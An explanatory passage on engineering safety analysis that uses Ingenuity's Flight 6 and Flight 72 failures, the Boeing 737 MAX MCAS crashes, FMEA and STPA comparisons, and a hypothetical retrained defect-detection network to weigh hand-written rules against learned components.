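Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, exposed a fault the team had not planned for. The software lost one image, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. At 4 metres per second, an error of one frame would put every feature about 13 centimetres from where the software expected it. The helicopter kept correcting errors that didn't exist and rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees.

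Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. JPL had designed the controls to tolerate large errors, including in timing, and the software ignored the camera during the last part of every landing. Engineers didn't need to foresee the lost picture to build either safeguard. A generous margin for error can protect a machine from some failures that engineers didn't foresee, and they can give a learned component such a margin too.

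### Flight 72

JPL had planned up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. Ingenuity did so well that it went on to scout ahead of the Perseverance rover for almost three years and eventually reached a region of steep, smooth sand ripples.

Ingenuity's navigation problems built up over three flights. SpaceNews reports that the navigation system was starting to have problems on Flight 70, although the team had seen similar trouble before. On Flight 71 these problems forced an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down at a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what JPL had designed it for. It appeared undamaged.

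The next flight was a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024). Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) found that about a second later the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was on the ground by 32 seconds. In the most likely sequence, it hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways and tipped sharply, and the force snapped all four blades. With limited data, the investigators could not rule out that wear or unseen damage from Flight 71 had weakened the blades.

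An FMEA team could have listed "loses track of its speed over smooth sand" before the launch, so the failure belonged in the residual-risk formula's sum and not in *H*. But listing a failure reduces the sum only if the team also adds a safeguard that works. The team had no working safeguard over the sand, so *u*, the share of failures that the safeguards don't catch, was close to 1.

The team could still have used this knowledge to decide not to fly. But after Flight 71 the helicopter was already standing on the sand, so any flight would have to start and probably end on similar ground. Leaving it there would have ended its flights just as a crash would. Ingenuity had completed 71 flights when only five were planned, and nobody was on board, so the hop was a reasonable risk. The same evidence would have been a strong reason to ground an aircraft with passengers.

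### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft already had a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

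In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US accident investigators examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. Their description of the original logic comes down to three rules:

1. If the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is above a threshold, move the stabilizer to push the nose down.
2. When the angle falls below the threshold, move the stabilizer back.
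3. If the pilots use the switches that adjust the stabilizer, stop. If the angle is still too high five seconds later, start again.

Under the first rule, a falsely high reading will push the nose down, and under the third, this will keep happening. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT) listed this reliance among nine factors that contributed to the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

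On that flight, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Soon after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots pulled it back up with their switches, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully undo MCAS's last few inputs, and the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

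AirInsight quotes KNKT's finding that MCAS could command up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly, so the total movement wasn't limited. If a pilot undoes 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree remains each time. After ten activations, the stabilizer is 5 degrees out of position, twice what a single activation can cause.

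On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the other sensor. The crew appear to have switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as Boeing's procedure required, but the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have been back on. MCAS moved the nose down once more, and 157 people died in the crash.

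### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

Boeing's hazard assessment had included this failure, in which MCAS wrongly moves the stabilizer as far as it can. Boeing rated the effect "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It defined a "major" failure as one that would be rare and could make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work.

The rating rested on assumptions about the pilots, which Boeing based on FAA guidance.

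| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise that the stabilizer is moving when it shouldn't | Several other warnings appeared at the same time |
| They respond within three seconds | The Lion Air crew took longer |
| They use their switches to remove the extra force on the controls | Both crews did, but not always fully |
| They follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer | Neither crew did so at the first activation |

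AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the three-second figure. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but it moved the simulated stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false reading. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. In a real sensor failure, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The NTSB found that Boeing had neither simulated these effects nor included them in the safety assessment that the board reviewed.

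According to AirlineRatings' account of KNKT's report, Boeing also did not look at repeated false activations. These would have seemed harmless because Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement by trimming. The tenth activation would then start from the same position as the first and be no more dangerous.

In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. According to the findings AirInsight quotes, the "major" rating meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. The process was circular, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots produced a mild rating that excused the company from the analysis most likely to test those assumptions.

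In the formula, Boeing had treated *u* as very small because it counted on pilots to catch the failure. NTSB describes three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS, the third being the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That crew also faced several activations, but they switched off the motor and landed safely. So two of the three crews lost their aircraft. Three flights are far too few to estimate *u*, but if it had been 1%, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would have been about 1 in 3,400. (There may have been other flights on which crews dealt with the problem and nobody investigated.)

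MCAS was easy to predict, but its main safeguard was a pilot under stress, whose decision rules no engineer can read. Its short, readable logic therefore gave little assurance about the system as a whole. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that KNKT also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots, and a Florida company that had supplied a component for the crash.

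### How complete and repeatable an FMEA is

Engineers had identified both of these failures in advance, but they don't identify every failure. In a 2009 study, Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to conduct separate failure mode and effects analyses of the use of two antibiotics. Only about 17% of the failures appeared on both teams' lists.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are already marked. The same method roughly estimates how many failures two teams both missed. Suppose each team lists 100 failures and 29 appear on both lists, which is 17% of the 171 different failures. The second team found 29% of the first team's failures. If it found the same share of all failures, there are about 100 / 0.29 = 345 in total, and about 174 are on neither list.

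This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some failures are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Two teams may also describe the same failure too differently for anyone to match them, which makes the lists look less complete than they are. Still, an overlap of 17% is too low to assume that one team's list is complete. A factory that wants to rely on its FMEA should have a second team do one independently, which costs much less than discovering in production the failures that the first team missed.

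The choice of method also matters. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment compared FMEA with fault tree analysis and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. STPA treats the system as a set of control loops and identifies when each control action, or its absence, would be dangerous. Each of three groups of seven students used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and the collision-avoidance system TCAS).

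| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported software safety requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", but its entries add up to 100% apart from rounding. They apparently divided each list's length by the combined length of all three, so the row shows which method produced the longest list, not how complete any list was. STPA took the most time but produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA (0.38% of the total against 0.35%). Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and only one group used each method on each system, so the experiment can't show whether a second group would have produced the same list.

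STPA plausibly has an advantage over FMEA in cases like these two. An FMEA usually begins with a part that fails, but Ingenuity's camera and software were working as designed when they could no longer track the ground. As Rismani and colleagues explain, an STPA team goes through each control action and considers what happens if the controller doesn't take it, takes it wrongly, or takes it at the wrong time. For MCAS, the team would ask when pushing the nose down is unsafe, and one answer is "when the angle is normal and the pilots are trying to climb". That answer is easy to find after two crashes, though, and an STPA team that shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots might have listed the hazard and still considered it manageable.

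### Repair after failure

When a hand-engineered component fails, engineers can usually trace the cause to particular steps and change them. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the failure.

The two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on one crashed 737 MAX and 59 degrees on the other, so a rule that compared them would have detected both faults. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. JPL has been testing new navigation software for future Mars helicopters on drones over desert dunes. JPL's *NASA Tests Drones in Death Valley, Preps for Martian Sands and Skies* (2025) reports that the tests have shown how different camera filters help a drone track the ground. The Space Review published a prediction that the problem that grounded Ingenuity would be "relatively easy to overcome".

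Repairing a neural network is less precise. Suppose the factory retrains its scratch network because it misses 40 of 400 scratched parts made of shiny metal, and the retrained network misses only 10. But retraining has changed millions of internal numbers, which the network also uses to judge the other 9,600 scratched parts. The old network missed 60 of those. The new one finds 25 of the 60 but misses 40 that the old one found, so it misses 75 in total.

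| Scratched parts missed | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny metal (400 parts) | 40 | 10 |
| Other metal (9,600 parts) | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The new network is better overall, but it misses 40 scratches that were caught before, and the engineers may not know what those scratches have in common. If they instead add the glare check to the hand-written program, its output stays the same for every photograph below the brightness limit, so they only have to retest the bright ones.

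Engineers can sometimes repair a network in the same way. The factory could send only the shiny parts to the new network and keep using the old one for the rest. The results for those other parts would stay the same, and the total would fall to 70. This works only if the engineers can name the condition and recognise it reliably, which again requires a predictable failure mode.

Repairs to hand-written rules can also go wrong. MCAS was a repair for the new engines' effect on the aircraft, and it introduced a worse problem than the one it solved. In a long set of rules like TCAS's, even a small change can take years to check. The advantage of hand-written rules is greatest in short programs, where engineers can work out everything a change will affect, including how it will affect the people who use the system.

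Engineers also have to repair a fault before it causes another crash. The second 737 MAX crash came 132 days after the first, before airlines had received the revised software. Boeing had sent crews a bulletin and the FAA had issued an emergency directive, but these measures relied on pilots to recognise the failure and respond correctly. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) includes both documents in its appendices. Suppose a fault causes one crash every 400 days on average across a fleet, and the repair takes 130 days. If the fleet keeps flying, the chance of another crash before the repair is ready is 1 − e^(−130/400), or about 28%.
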